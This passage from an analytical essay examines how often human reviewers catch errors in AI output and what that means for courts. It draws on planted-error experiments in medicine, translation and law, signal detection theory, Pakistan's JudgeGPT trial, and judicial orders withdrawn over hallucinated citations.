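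*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) examined work that law students had completed with AI for hallucinations. It found that Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources before it answers, did not increase them. Counting hallucinations in finished work measures the errors that remain, which are what matter to a litigant. But the count doesn't show whether the tool rarely hallucinated or the students caught its hallucinations, and a court needs to know which before deciding how much review to keep.

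In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors but had AI models look for them. They based the types of error on real court filings and inserted the errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up over several steps, had the best result, finding 84.4 percent of the errors. Its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was much lower, which implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct. A clerk who used it would therefore have to recheck many sound citations. All the models had trouble with subtle errors.

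In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) asked 380 Indian law students how often they check AI citations against a law report or database. Students who had come across several invented citations rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. The researchers suggest that bad experiences lead people to check, but the reverse is just as plausible, because students who check more will discover more invented citations. The survey relied on students' own accounts of their habits and did not test whether they would find an error.

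The same researchers asked three AI systems to decide 60 contract law problems and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong answer with a confidence of 9 or higher on 31.7 percent of the problems, Perplexity on 15 percent and ChatGPT on 6.7 percent. The researchers told each system to answer as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict, which may have encouraged overconfidence. Still, a reviewer who skipped the answers rated 9 or higher would have missed many of the errors.

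The materials for a proper test already exist. A court could give its law clerks a few dozen of Liu and colleagues' altered excerpts, mixed with unaltered ones, and compare their results with GPT-5's. Researchers could test a different skill with the Los Angeles files, because they have already established which requirements each case meets. They could reverse the assistant's recommendation in some cases, give the cases to the court's own attorneys with four minutes per case, and count how many reversed recommendations the attorneys accept.

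## Experiments with planted errors in medicine and other fields

Researchers in medicine and translation have used planted errors to test working professionals, a test that courts lack. Williams considers the catch rate the most critical figure for human review. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that over-reliance is difficult to prove because for many decisions nobody can say what the correct outcome was. Planted errors avoid this problem because researchers know in advance what reviewers should catch.

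### Physicians checking replies to patients

A doctor who checks an AI-drafted reply to a patient does work much like that of a clerk who checks an AI-drafted notice to a litigant. More than 100 health systems already use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. In 2025, Biro and colleagues published a simulation of this work in *npj Digital Medicine*. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites read 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft reply, and edited the drafts before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

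Two of the four contained incorrect information: one misspelled the name of a medication, and one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two left out urgent information. One didn't address signs of a possible blood clot, and the other attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

For each of the four faulty drafts, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct the error. The 20 physicians missed two thirds of the errors on average, and only one corrected all four. If clerks in the invented office caught a third of errors instead of 60 percent, full review would leave about 133 faulty documents a month instead of 80.

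Seven to nine of the physicians (35 to 45 percent) sent each faulty draft without any edits, and at least four others edited each one but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have mistakenly counted those four as careful reviewers. Ninety percent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 percent considered the drafts safe to use.

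*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, a quarter to a third of each. This seems to conflict with Williams's argument that nothing in an output points to what is absent, but the physicians had the patient's message in front of them, and anyone who recognized the symptoms could see that the draft ignored them. A law clerk who compares a summary with a motion is in a similar position, but one who checks a research memo has no such document to compare it with.

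The comparison is very rough because it used only two drafts of each kind. Real practice also differs from the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. Doctors may be more careful with real patients, but the simulation shows that an edited draft can still contain its original error.

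### Correcting translations and transcripts

In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations of English medical abstracts and social media posts into Italian or Dutch. Each translator worked through 64 documents totaling 8,744 words, with the English beside the translation. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, for example by removing a "not" or swapping two numbers.

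Six translators worked on text without highlights and corrected 44 percent of the planted errors. The other 18 saw highlights on words that might be wrong and corrected 60 to 63 percent. The table compares the first six with six whose highlights were based on the translation model's uncertainty. Those highlights marked all 13 planted errors.

| Planted error | Corrected without highlights | Corrected with highlights |
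|---|---|---|
| Wrong acronym (4 errors) | 1 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Wrong or swapped numbers (2) | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| "Not" removed or verb reversed (2) | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Wrong or too literal names and titles (3) | 11 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Wrong term or added text (2) | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Total | 34 of 78 | 47 of 78 |

The result for acronyms is the most troubling for courts. Translators needed no medical knowledge to check the letters against the correct ones in the next column, yet those without highlights made the correction only once in 24 chances. A wrong acronym doesn't make a sentence read oddly, so someone reading for sense may miss it. Case numbers and statute citations are similar strings of characters. A clerk who only has to compare a case number with the page would probably do much better than the translators did, but one who reads a whole notice for sense might not.

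The translators also left 40 percent of the highlighted planted errors uncorrected. Several complained that the highlights often marked correct text, and some said they had learned to ignore them.

Professionals also leave real terminology errors in the machine translations they correct. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators left an average of 2.6 such errors per text and experts in language technology left 1.6, although both groups apparently corrected most of the software's terminology errors.

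Checking a transcript is different because the reviewer has to compare text with sound. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) ran about 65 minutes of clear recordings through CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's speech recognition software. The speakers were 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester with regional accents. Errors made up about 10 percent of the transcripts. Most were substitutions, in which the software wrote something other than what the speaker said.

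Many substitutions were nonsense that a reader would notice, such as "good monkey" for "Gurmukhi", the script used for Punjabi. But 26.5 percent changed the meaning while still making sense and sounding roughly like the recording. There were about 210 of these errors, or three per minute of speech. In one, "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that", an error that could change the outcome of a case if it occurred in a witness's testimony.

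A pilot study by Harrington and a colleague tested how well people correct such transcripts. Even with good audio, fewer than half of the participants corrected wrong place names and pronouns. Other errors give a reviewer few clues. In the 65 minutes of recordings, the software skipped one stretch of about 50 words without marking the gap. It also supplied words for 57 of the 69 passages that the researchers could not make out.

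Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in health care, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in automatically transcribed notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Errors were so common that reviewers had good reason to expect one in each note.

### Wrong advice to trained physicians

Professionals can also receive AI output as advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians received the recommendations as ChatGPT wrote them. For the other half, the researchers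 inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent on a rubric that covered the diagnosis, the reasoning and the proposed next steps. Those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These averages cover all six patients. If the errors hurt performance only on the three altered cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

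Consulting the advice was optional, and only about 70 percent of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The loss was therefore probably even larger among those who read a wrong recommendation. Every physician in the trial took the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped, but 20 hours of it did not solve the problem.

### Why reviewers miss errors they could find

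Automation bias is the best documented cause. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

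Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. Ten correct suggestions were apparently enough for the radiologists to trust later ones, and court software that has worked for a month will have produced thousands of correct entries.

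A draft can also change what a reviewer perceives. Psychologists call the pull of a first value or version anchoring. Harrington and colleagues describe a related effect in speech, priming, in which reading a transcript influences the words a listener hears. They experienced this while editing the software's transcript to produce a correct one for their study. Although they were trained phoneticians, they missed several errors in the first rounds and needed several drafts to find them. Someone who types a transcript from scratch avoids this effect because there is no earlier version to read. An AI summary may similarly influence a judge who reads it before the motion, which supports the practice of some early adopters, who decide a case before they ask AI for a draft.

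Vigilance can also fade when almost everything is correct. Biro and colleagues suggest that this happened in the message study, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no errors. An influential review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarized in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributes complacency to how people divide their limited attention. This explanation is plausible for a clerk who approves entries between phone calls, but it is conjecture for the message study, because 18 messages make a short session. A direct test would place the same error early in the session for some reviewers and late for others.

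Even fully alert reviewers may also miss errors because errors are rare. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last 200 documents has good reason to think that an odd-looking date in the next one is probably right. To see how much this matters, it helps to consider separately how well reviewers tell good output from bad and how readily they object.

### Ability and readiness to object

Signal detection theory makes that separation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to checking AI text. The method needs two figures: the hit rate *H*, which is the share of faulty items the reviewer corrects, and the false alarm rate *F*, the share of sound items the reviewer wrongly changes. The function *z* converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Then:

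- ability (sensitivity): *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- reluctance to object (criterion): *k* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Suppose Carla, a clerk in the invented office, corrects 60 percent of faulty documents and wrongly changes 5 percent of sound ones. Her colleague David corrects 84 percent of faulty documents and wrongly changes 18 percent of sound ones. Both have a *d′* of about 1.9, so David is no better at recognizing errors. He objects more readily, with a *k* of about 0 compared with Carla's 0.7. Across 10,000 documents, David would correct 48 more errors than Carla and wrongly change almost 1,300 more sound documents.

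A catch rate alone, like the one third in the message study, therefore can't show whether reviewers failed to recognize errors or noticed something odd and let it go. These problems need different remedies, so a court that plants errors should also count how many correct entries its clerks change. If it plants only a few errors, it needs to adjust the catch rate slightly, because a clerk who catches all four planted errors would otherwise have an infinite *d′*. The usual adjustment adds half to the number caught and one to the number planted, which turns four out of four into 90 percent.

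*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that people using two designs of AI support can perform equally well even though one design changes how much evidence they require before deciding. A court that compared only its clerks' accuracy under two systems would miss this change.

In the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), accepting more advice improves people's results when the AI is more accurate than they are and worsens them when it is less accurate. A clerk who stops questioning a more accurate tool may therefore be acting sensibly on average, but the errors the clerk misses can still harm individual litigants.

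### Whether better models make errors harder to catch

Signal detection also gives the best threshold for objecting. Counting only the costs of mistakes, a reviewer should object when the evidence is at least *β* times as likely to come from a faulty document as from a sound one, where

*β* = (share of sound documents / share of faulty documents) × (cost of a needless objection / cost of a missed error).

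When errors become rarer, *β* rises, so the reviewer should demand stronger evidence. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the catch rate is Φ(*d′*/2 − ln *β*/*d′*), where Φ is the inverse of *z*. The table applies this formula to clerks as able as Carla and David, who read all 10,000 documents. The calculation assumes that a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless objection.

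| Error rate | Faulty documents | Best catch rate | Needless objections | Faulty documents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 92% | About 2,560 | 152 |
| 2% | 200 | 55% | About 360 | 91 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 27% | About 58 | 37 |

These reviewers don't tire, and they never trust the software more than its accuracy justifies, but their catch rate still falls from 92 to 27 percent as the software improves. So a low catch rate is not always a sign of carelessness, and a rate measured with poor software will overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch with better software.

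The number of faulty documents left falls too, from 152 to 37. In this model, a better tool leaves fewer errors in the record even though reviewers catch a smaller share of them. But the review becomes less valuable. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, clerks read 10,000 documents to correct 13. A court could tell them to object far more readily, as if a missed error did 100 times the harm of a needless objection. They would then catch about 72 percent of the faulty documents but would also raise more than 900 needless objections.

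The rarity of errors matters much less when they are easy to recognize. For a reviewer with a *d′* of 4, the best catch rate falls only from about 95 percent at a 2 percent error rate to 89 percent at 0.5 percent. Comparing a date with its source page may be that easy for a clerk who actually looks, but judging whether a summary is fair to both sides is harder.

The remaining errors may be harder to recognize than the old ones, and the model does not account for this. More than half of the substitutions that changed the meaning in Harrington and colleagues' transcripts made no sense in context. If a better system removed those first, reviewers would face fewer errors, but a larger share of them would read well. Harrington and colleagues also found errors of this kind, in which the software produced a grammatical sentence instead of one that matched the sounds on the recording.

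Experiments have not established how large either effect is. The planted-error studies in medicine used high error rates: 22 percent of the drafts in the message study, 30 percent of the later mammograms, and half of the altered group's recommendations in the Pakistan study. If people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, reviewers of more accurate software would do worse than these participants.

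*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) offers some evidence on rarer errors. In a trial with pathologists, the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3 percent. The researchers counted harm from adopting the AI's error in only 12 of those. This is reassuring, but the pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because some pathologists may have reached a wrong diagnosis with or without the AI. A proper test would give similar reviewers the same errors at several rates.

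### Why the Los Angeles students did better

The students in the Los Angeles trial corrected at least half of the assistant's mistakes, while the physicians in the message study corrected a third. The rarity of mistakes can't explain the difference, since the students' assistant was wrong in only about 7 percent of its decisions.

The quoted sources probably explain part of the difference. People defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A student could click on a citation and read the highlighted line, whereas a physician had to work out from the patient's symptoms what the draft should have said.

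The students' task also made errors harder to pass over, because they had to answer "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement, whereas a physician could send a reply without considering every sentence. The students could also correct a wrong answer by reversing it, but a physician who sensed a problem still had to identify it and write the correct advice. The message study used a small set of serious errors, while the assistant's errors were whatever mistakes it happened to make, and some may have been obvious.

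The students were also quite ready to object, since they rejected correct advice at least 39 times. Applying the formulas above to the trial's counts of defective and valid filings gives a *d′* of about 1.9 for students without the assistant and 2.6 for those with it, while *k* stays near 0.28. These figures are approximate because the calculation combines seven requirements of different difficulty, but they suggest that the assistant made it easier to tell good filings from bad ones and did more than change how readily students objected.

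Source links have a weakness, however. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw the assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

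In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it.

These groups are small, and the physicians were not randomly assigned to see convincing or unconvincing sources. The questions with convincing sources may have been harder, and physicians whom the assistant had already persuaded may have judged its sources more favorably. Even so, a difference between 92 and 35 percent is hard to dismiss.

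The Los Angeles software prevents invented quotations, but it can still cite a real quotation in support of a wrong conclusion. If the students behaved like the physicians, they would have caught few of these mistakes. The trial's overall figures would not show this, because such mistakes seem to have been rare.

### How well the results carry over to courts

Court staff differ from the people in these experiments in several ways, some of which could raise the share of errors they catch and others lower it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Catch rates measured in a clinic are therefore a rough guide to what could happen in a clerk's office.

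The physicians in Pakistan also had more time, with over 12 minutes per patient, than the attorneys in Los Angeles, who have about four per file. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how time pressure affected medical experts who estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, while correct advice led them to fix a wrong one 29 times. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

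The 7 percent looks low next to the other results partly because it counts all assessments, including those where the advice was right. In Chanda and colleagues' trial, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the assistant could have misled them, or 35 percent. Those same 17 cases are about 2 percent of all 736 decisions, and a vendor could truthfully report either figure to a court.

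Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between how quickly translators worked and how much they improved the text, so a fast reviewer isn't necessarily careless. But those translators chose their own pace, which a clerk with a backlog can't do.

Knowledge of the subject probably protects reviewers more than knowledge of AI. The Pakistani physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training and still followed bad advice, while the experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the inexperienced ones. New York requires judges and court staff to take a course before using generative AI, but a new law clerk who has taken it may still accept a misstated rule that a judge with 20 years on the bench would notice.

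Errors should be easier to catch in many court tasks because the reviewer has the source. A clerk checking extracted data can compare it with the filing on the screen, which is simpler than diagnosing a patient from a message. But access to the source helps only if the reviewer checks the relevant detail against it. The translators had the source in the next column and still missed nearly all the wrong acronyms.

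Accountability might make judges more careful than physicians in a simulation, because a judge signs a real order and may have to explain an invented case in public. Accountability is weaker in a clerk's office, where a wrong entry may go unnoticed for months and nobody may trace it to the person who approved it. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the EU's AI Act leaves awareness of automation bias to the makers of AI systems, although the bias also has individual, motivational and organizational causes, which a maker can't control. For example, a maker's on-screen warning doesn't change how many entries the court requires a clerk to approve in an hour.

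## Evidence from courts already using AI

Experiments on students and physicians do not establish how judges and court staff behave when they use AI in their own cases. In the largest study of that question, *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, a chatbot for Pakistan's trial courts, and tested it with 1,559 judges from 118 courts, about half of the country's trial judges. The results are fairly informative about how fast the courts worked, but much less so about how many AI errors the judges missed.

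### The JudgeGPT trial

The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups. In the first, 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and a course on using it in their work. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology. The remaining 182 received only the general course.

JudgeGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, the software searched about 129,000 judgments and statutes by keyword and gave the model the ten best-matching passages. Footnotes in the answer linked to those passages. The JudgeGPT course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures with assignments. Judges learned about invented citations and practiced checking answers against their sources. Those who took this course later sent JudgeGPT about 212 prompts each on average, compared with about 25 for those who had the tool but took the general course.

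Court records in Pakistan count resolved cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts where many judges had taken the JudgeGPT course in March 2024 with districts where few had. In the median district, where about 20 percent of judges had taken the course, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases in a year than they would have with no trained judges, an increase of 6.3 percent.

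This effect is surprisingly large. If only the trained judges sped up, each of them resolved nearly a third more cases, or about 440 extra cases a year at the average judge's pace. They sent JudgeGPT only about half that many prompts. A judge could reuse one drafted order in many similar cases, but some of the increase may have other causes. For example, judges volunteered for the trial, so districts with many trained judges may also have had more judges who were keen to modernize. However, the researchers found that the districts' measured characteristics were balanced before the trial.

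### How training changed what judges asked

Mehmood and colleagues sorted the prompts by task and found that legal research, improving text and generating text were the most common. Compared with judges who took the general course, those who took the JudgeGPT course devoted a larger share of their prompts to improving text and summarizing, and a smaller share to open legal questions, which aren't tied to a specific law or precedent. The trainers had warned that such questions were especially likely to produce invented answers.

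The tasks differ in how long the output takes to check. A judge who asks JudgeGPT to tidy a paragraph knows what it should mean and can compare the two versions in a minute. A summary takes longer, but the judge can check it against the file. To check the answer to an open question, such as when a court may excuse a late claim, the judge has to research the law. The footnotes help only in part, because the keyword search may miss a controlling case that uses different words from the judge's question, and the judge would not learn from the ten passages that the case exists.

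Training reduced the share of open questions but not necessarily their number. Trained judges sent more than eight times as many prompts as the other group, so even if the course had halved the share, they would have asked about four times as many open questions. A court that trains its staff may therefore end up with more output that is hard to check.

In about a fifth of all prompts, judges delegated substantive work by asking JudgeGPT to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input from them. At that rate, each trained judge would have made about 40 such requests. In another fifth, the judge seemed to have settled the result already and wanted help wording it. In most of the rest, judges asked for explanations of law or procedure. The course seems to have encouraged judges to decide for themselves before asking for a draft.

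A judge who asked JudgeGPT to make a decision may have rejected or rewritten its answer, so the request alone doesn't show that the judge delegated the decision. The researchers could find out, because they have the chat logs and about 4,000 opinions that participating judges wrote before and after the training. If they could match the logs to the opinions, they could count how many wrong citations in JudgeGPT's answers reappear in the opinions. That would show roughly how often working judges catch these errors.

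### Why appeal rates are a weak measure of missed errors

The trial's main evidence on quality is the number of appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, which fell by less than 1 percent as the share of trained judges rose by 20 percentage points. The fall is too uncertain to count as an improvement because it isn't statistically significant under the strictest corrections for testing many outcomes. But the researchers take the lack of an increase as a sign that judges didn't sacrifice the quality of their decisions for speed.

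An appeal rate can stay flat while many errors go through. Suppose a court resolves 10,000 cases a year and the parties appeal 200 of them. The judges then begin to use AI and miss a serious AI error in 100 of their judgments. If one in twenty affected parties appeals because of the error, the court receives five more appeals. The rate rises from 20 to 20.5 per 1,000 cases, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary variation, and the other 95 faulty judgments stand.

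The extra cases could also push the appeal rate down. Suppose AI helps the same court resolve 630 more cases, all simple and none appealed. If the number of appeals stayed at 200, the rate would fall to 18.8 per 1,000. If the rate fell only to about 19.85, as in Pakistan, the original 10,000 cases would have produced about 211 appeals. Appeals among the cases the court would have resolved anyway can therefore rise by more than 5 percent even when the overall rate falls slightly.

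Mehmood and colleagues also had records only up to December 2024, about nine months after the first judges took the course. The appeals they counted go to other judges within the same trial courts. Reversal rates in higher courts would be more informative, but the researchers expect to wait several years for that data.

The researchers also had a GPT model choose the better of two opinions by each judge, one from before the training and one from after. It preferred the later opinion in about 59 percent of comparisons for judges who had taken the JudgeGPT course and 42 percent for those without the tool. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model about 71 percent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. The criteria were clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall legal quality. None of these requires anyone to look up a citation, so a well-written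 opinion that rests on an invented case could win.

### Automated filing review in Texas

Pakistan's judges chose when to use AI and read each answer as it arrived. In clerks' offices, software may process documents without anyone prompting it, and staff review its work later. The National Center for State Courts describes the Texas software, from CSI and Tyler Technologies, as a combination of AI and robotic process automation that checks whether electronic filings meet the minimum standards for acceptance. Nothing in the description suggests that the software is generative. Its use provides evidence about how people supervise automation, but its error rates don't apply to a language model that writes summaries.

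The court started with one type of case. Staff reviewed the software's decisions and gave feedback, and the court added other types as its confidence grew. The review took extra staff time at the start, when the software was wrong most often.

After weekend approvals piled up, the court began running the software only during business hours, which probably shortened the time between approval and review. Previously, a filing approved on Friday evening could wait until Monday for review. But staff still had the same number of filings to read, and people who filed on Saturday now had to wait until Monday for the software to process their filings.

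The National Center for State Courts reports an accuracy of almost 95 percent and calls this "better than human performance", but gives no accuracy figure for the staff. It also doesn't explain who judged the software's decisions or whether they drew a random sample. If the figure comes from staff corrections and staff catch 60 percent of errors, a measured error rate of 5 percent would mean a true rate of about 8 percent. Measured accuracy could then rise without any change in the software, because staff who spend less time on review find fewer errors, and the Texas staff spent less and less time on it.

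As in the Los Angeles trial, a single accuracy figure combines wrongly accepted filings with wrongly rejected ones. A wrongful rejection may cause the filer to miss a deadline. A court that publishes an error rate should report the two kinds of error separately, along with how many filings it checked and how it chose them.

If the UK government publishes its study of whether Justice Transcribe meets the standard for Crown Court transcripts, courts may have better figures on transcription errors. The study could give an error rate for one tool on real court recordings. Courts that translate notices would need a similar test, because error rates for medical abstracts and social media posts are a poor guide to how accurately a tool would translate an eviction notice.

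### Testing Alaska's probate chatbot

Alaska's courts have published more than most about how they test their AI. Their chatbot, AVA, answers the public's questions about probate, the process for distributing a dead person's property. Before the launch in January 2026, the courts' team wrote 91 questions that users might ask. According to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, the team asked AVA each one, recorded the answer and judged its accuracy and clarity. The developer, LawDroid, then improved the answers, and the team repeated the process several times.

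The team later cut the list to 15 questions for continued quality control, though an NBC News report reproduced by the AI Incident Database gives the number as 16. In that report, Jeannie Sato, the court system's director of access to justice services, said the longer test took too much time to run and evaluate, given what was at stake and the need for human review. If each answer took ten minutes to review, 91 answers would take about 15 hours and 15 answers would take two and a half.

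The shorter list makes the test much less likely to catch errors. Suppose an update to the model makes 5 percent of AVA's answers wrong. If the questions were typical of what people ask, a reviewer who recognizes every wrong answer would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one among 91 answers, but only 54 percent among 15. The team may have reduced this loss by keeping the hardest or most important questions.

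Even a perfect score on all 91 questions would not establish AVA's error rate. LawDroid improved the chatbot using the answers to those questions, so it should do better on them than on new ones. Real users also phrase things badly, leave out facts and ask about situations the team didn't think of. A random sample of real conversations would avoid both problems.

According to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page, the court keeps transcripts of questions and answers and may work with outside organizations to audit the answers and publish a report. The court could draw such a sample from these transcripts. A published audit would be valuable to other courts, particularly if it gave the number of conversations, how they were selected and the share with an error that could affect someone's case.

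In the meantime, the court leaves it to users to check each answer before they use it. AVA answers only from the court's own self-help pages and links to the ones it used, and the court tells people to review those pages. This should help them catch an answer that contradicts its source. It helps less when the answer leaves out a step, since people usually use the chatbot because they don't know the steps.

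### Two federal orders that judges withdrew

In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew decisions after the parties pointed out errors. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether they had used AI. In their replies, the judges explained unusually directly how their offices had issued decisions containing unchecked AI output.

The New Jersey case was a securities lawsuit against CorMedix. The court published Judge Julien Neals's opinion on June 30. Twenty-two days later, the defendants' lawyers wrote to the court about it. According to Grassley (2025), they had found statements their clients denied making, quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions, and misstated case outcomes.

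In his reply, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without telling anyone, breaking both Neals's rule and the law school's. Every draft in his chambers is supposed to go through several levels of review, including cite-checking software whose work the law clerks verify. Someone mistakenly posted an early draft on the docket, the court's public record of the case, before any of this review. Neals called this "human error" but didn't identify who posted the draft or explain why nothing prevented it.

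In the Mississippi case, a teachers' union and others challenged a state law. The judge, Wingate (2025), wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a temporary restraining order by synthesizing public information from the docket. His chambers also had several levels of review, but again an early draft reached the docket without going through them. The court issued the order on July 20 and replaced it on July 23, after the defendants asked the judge to clarify or correct it.

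Between them, the two orders misquoted state law, referred to people who did not appear in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

If the judges' accounts are right, nobody in either office carried out the usual review, so the two cases don't show what share of errors that review catches. Both offices had rules for handling drafts, but apparently nothing prevented someone from posting one that hadn't gone through the process. By contrast, when a bank requires two signatures on a payment, its software won't send the money until both people have signed.

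The judges responded differently. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it, and his clerks must print all the cited cases from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach them to the final draft. Printing the cases should expose invented ones, because they won't be in Westlaw, and it lets the judge check quotations against the original text. It won't reveal a relevant case that the draft leaves out, and it would have prevented the July mistake only if the person posting an order had to see the printed cases first.

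Neals replaced his spoken ban on generative AI in research and drafting with a written one and strengthened his review process. The written rule makes clear what he allows, but the intern had also violated a strict school policy, so someone could still break it. A ban can even make review less careful, because a law clerk who believes that nobody in the office uses AI has less reason to suspect that a well-formed citation is invented.

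Other judges allow AI but specify how its output must be checked. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, requires his staff to clear new tools with him and to check all AI-generated content in the legal databases Westlaw or Lexis. Staff who are allowed to use AI have less reason to hide it, so a reviewer is more likely to know which drafts need extra attention. It is unknown whether Rodriguez's staff catch more errors than Neals's.

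### Orders that lawyers drafted and judges signed

AI errors can also enter a court's decision through lawyers' drafts. Judges in many American state courts commonly ask one side's lawyer to prepare a proposed order, according to *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The judge may edit the proposal or simply sign it. If the lawyer used AI, the judge is reviewing AI output, perhaps without knowing it.

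In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025) describes a Georgia trial court order that relied on two cases that do not exist. The order denied a woman's request to reopen her divorce, which she had made because her husband gave notice of the lawsuit by publication instead of making a proper effort to find her. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appears to have written the order. She had already cited the same two cases in her response to the wife's request, so the judge and the wife's side could have looked them up before the judge ruled.

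The wife pointed out the invented cases on appeal. Lynch's reply ignored the point, and 11 of its 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. In June 2025 the appeals court vacated (cancelled) the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing, and fined Lynch $2,500. The judges suspected AI but made no finding on how the cases got into the order, because an appeals court doesn't take evidence on disputed facts.

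The order could easily have stood. The wife needed the court's permission to appeal, and she had no transcript of the hearing. Without a transcript, Georgia's appeals courts normally presume that the trial judge followed the law. She overcame that presumption because anyone could verify that the two cases did not exist. This would have been much harder if the order had slightly misstated real cases.

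A more serious Georgia case concerned Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder. In *Payne v. State*, Land (2026) recounts that prosecutor Deborah Leslie used AI to write the state's briefs and a proposed order denying Payne a new trial. Leslie did not verify the citations. The trial court issued the order in September 2025, and the errors were discovered only when the case reached the Georgia Supreme Court. *Did a Clayton County prosecutor use artificial intelligence* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that Chief Justice Nels Peterson told Leslie at the March 2026 hearing that the order cited at least five nonexistent cases and at least five more that did not support the points they were cited for.

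In May the court vacated the order, which had stood for almost eight months. It suspended Leslie from practicing before it for six months and barred lawyers for either side from writing the new order. It also encouraged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully, keeping in mind that the drafter may have used AI.

The case also shows how hard a complete check is. After the hearing, the Supreme Court listed nine bad citations in the trial court's order. By the time of its opinion six weeks later, it had identified at least two more, one of them with Leslie's help. These senior judges knew that the order contained AI errors and were looking for them. A trial judge without that warning would probably miss more.

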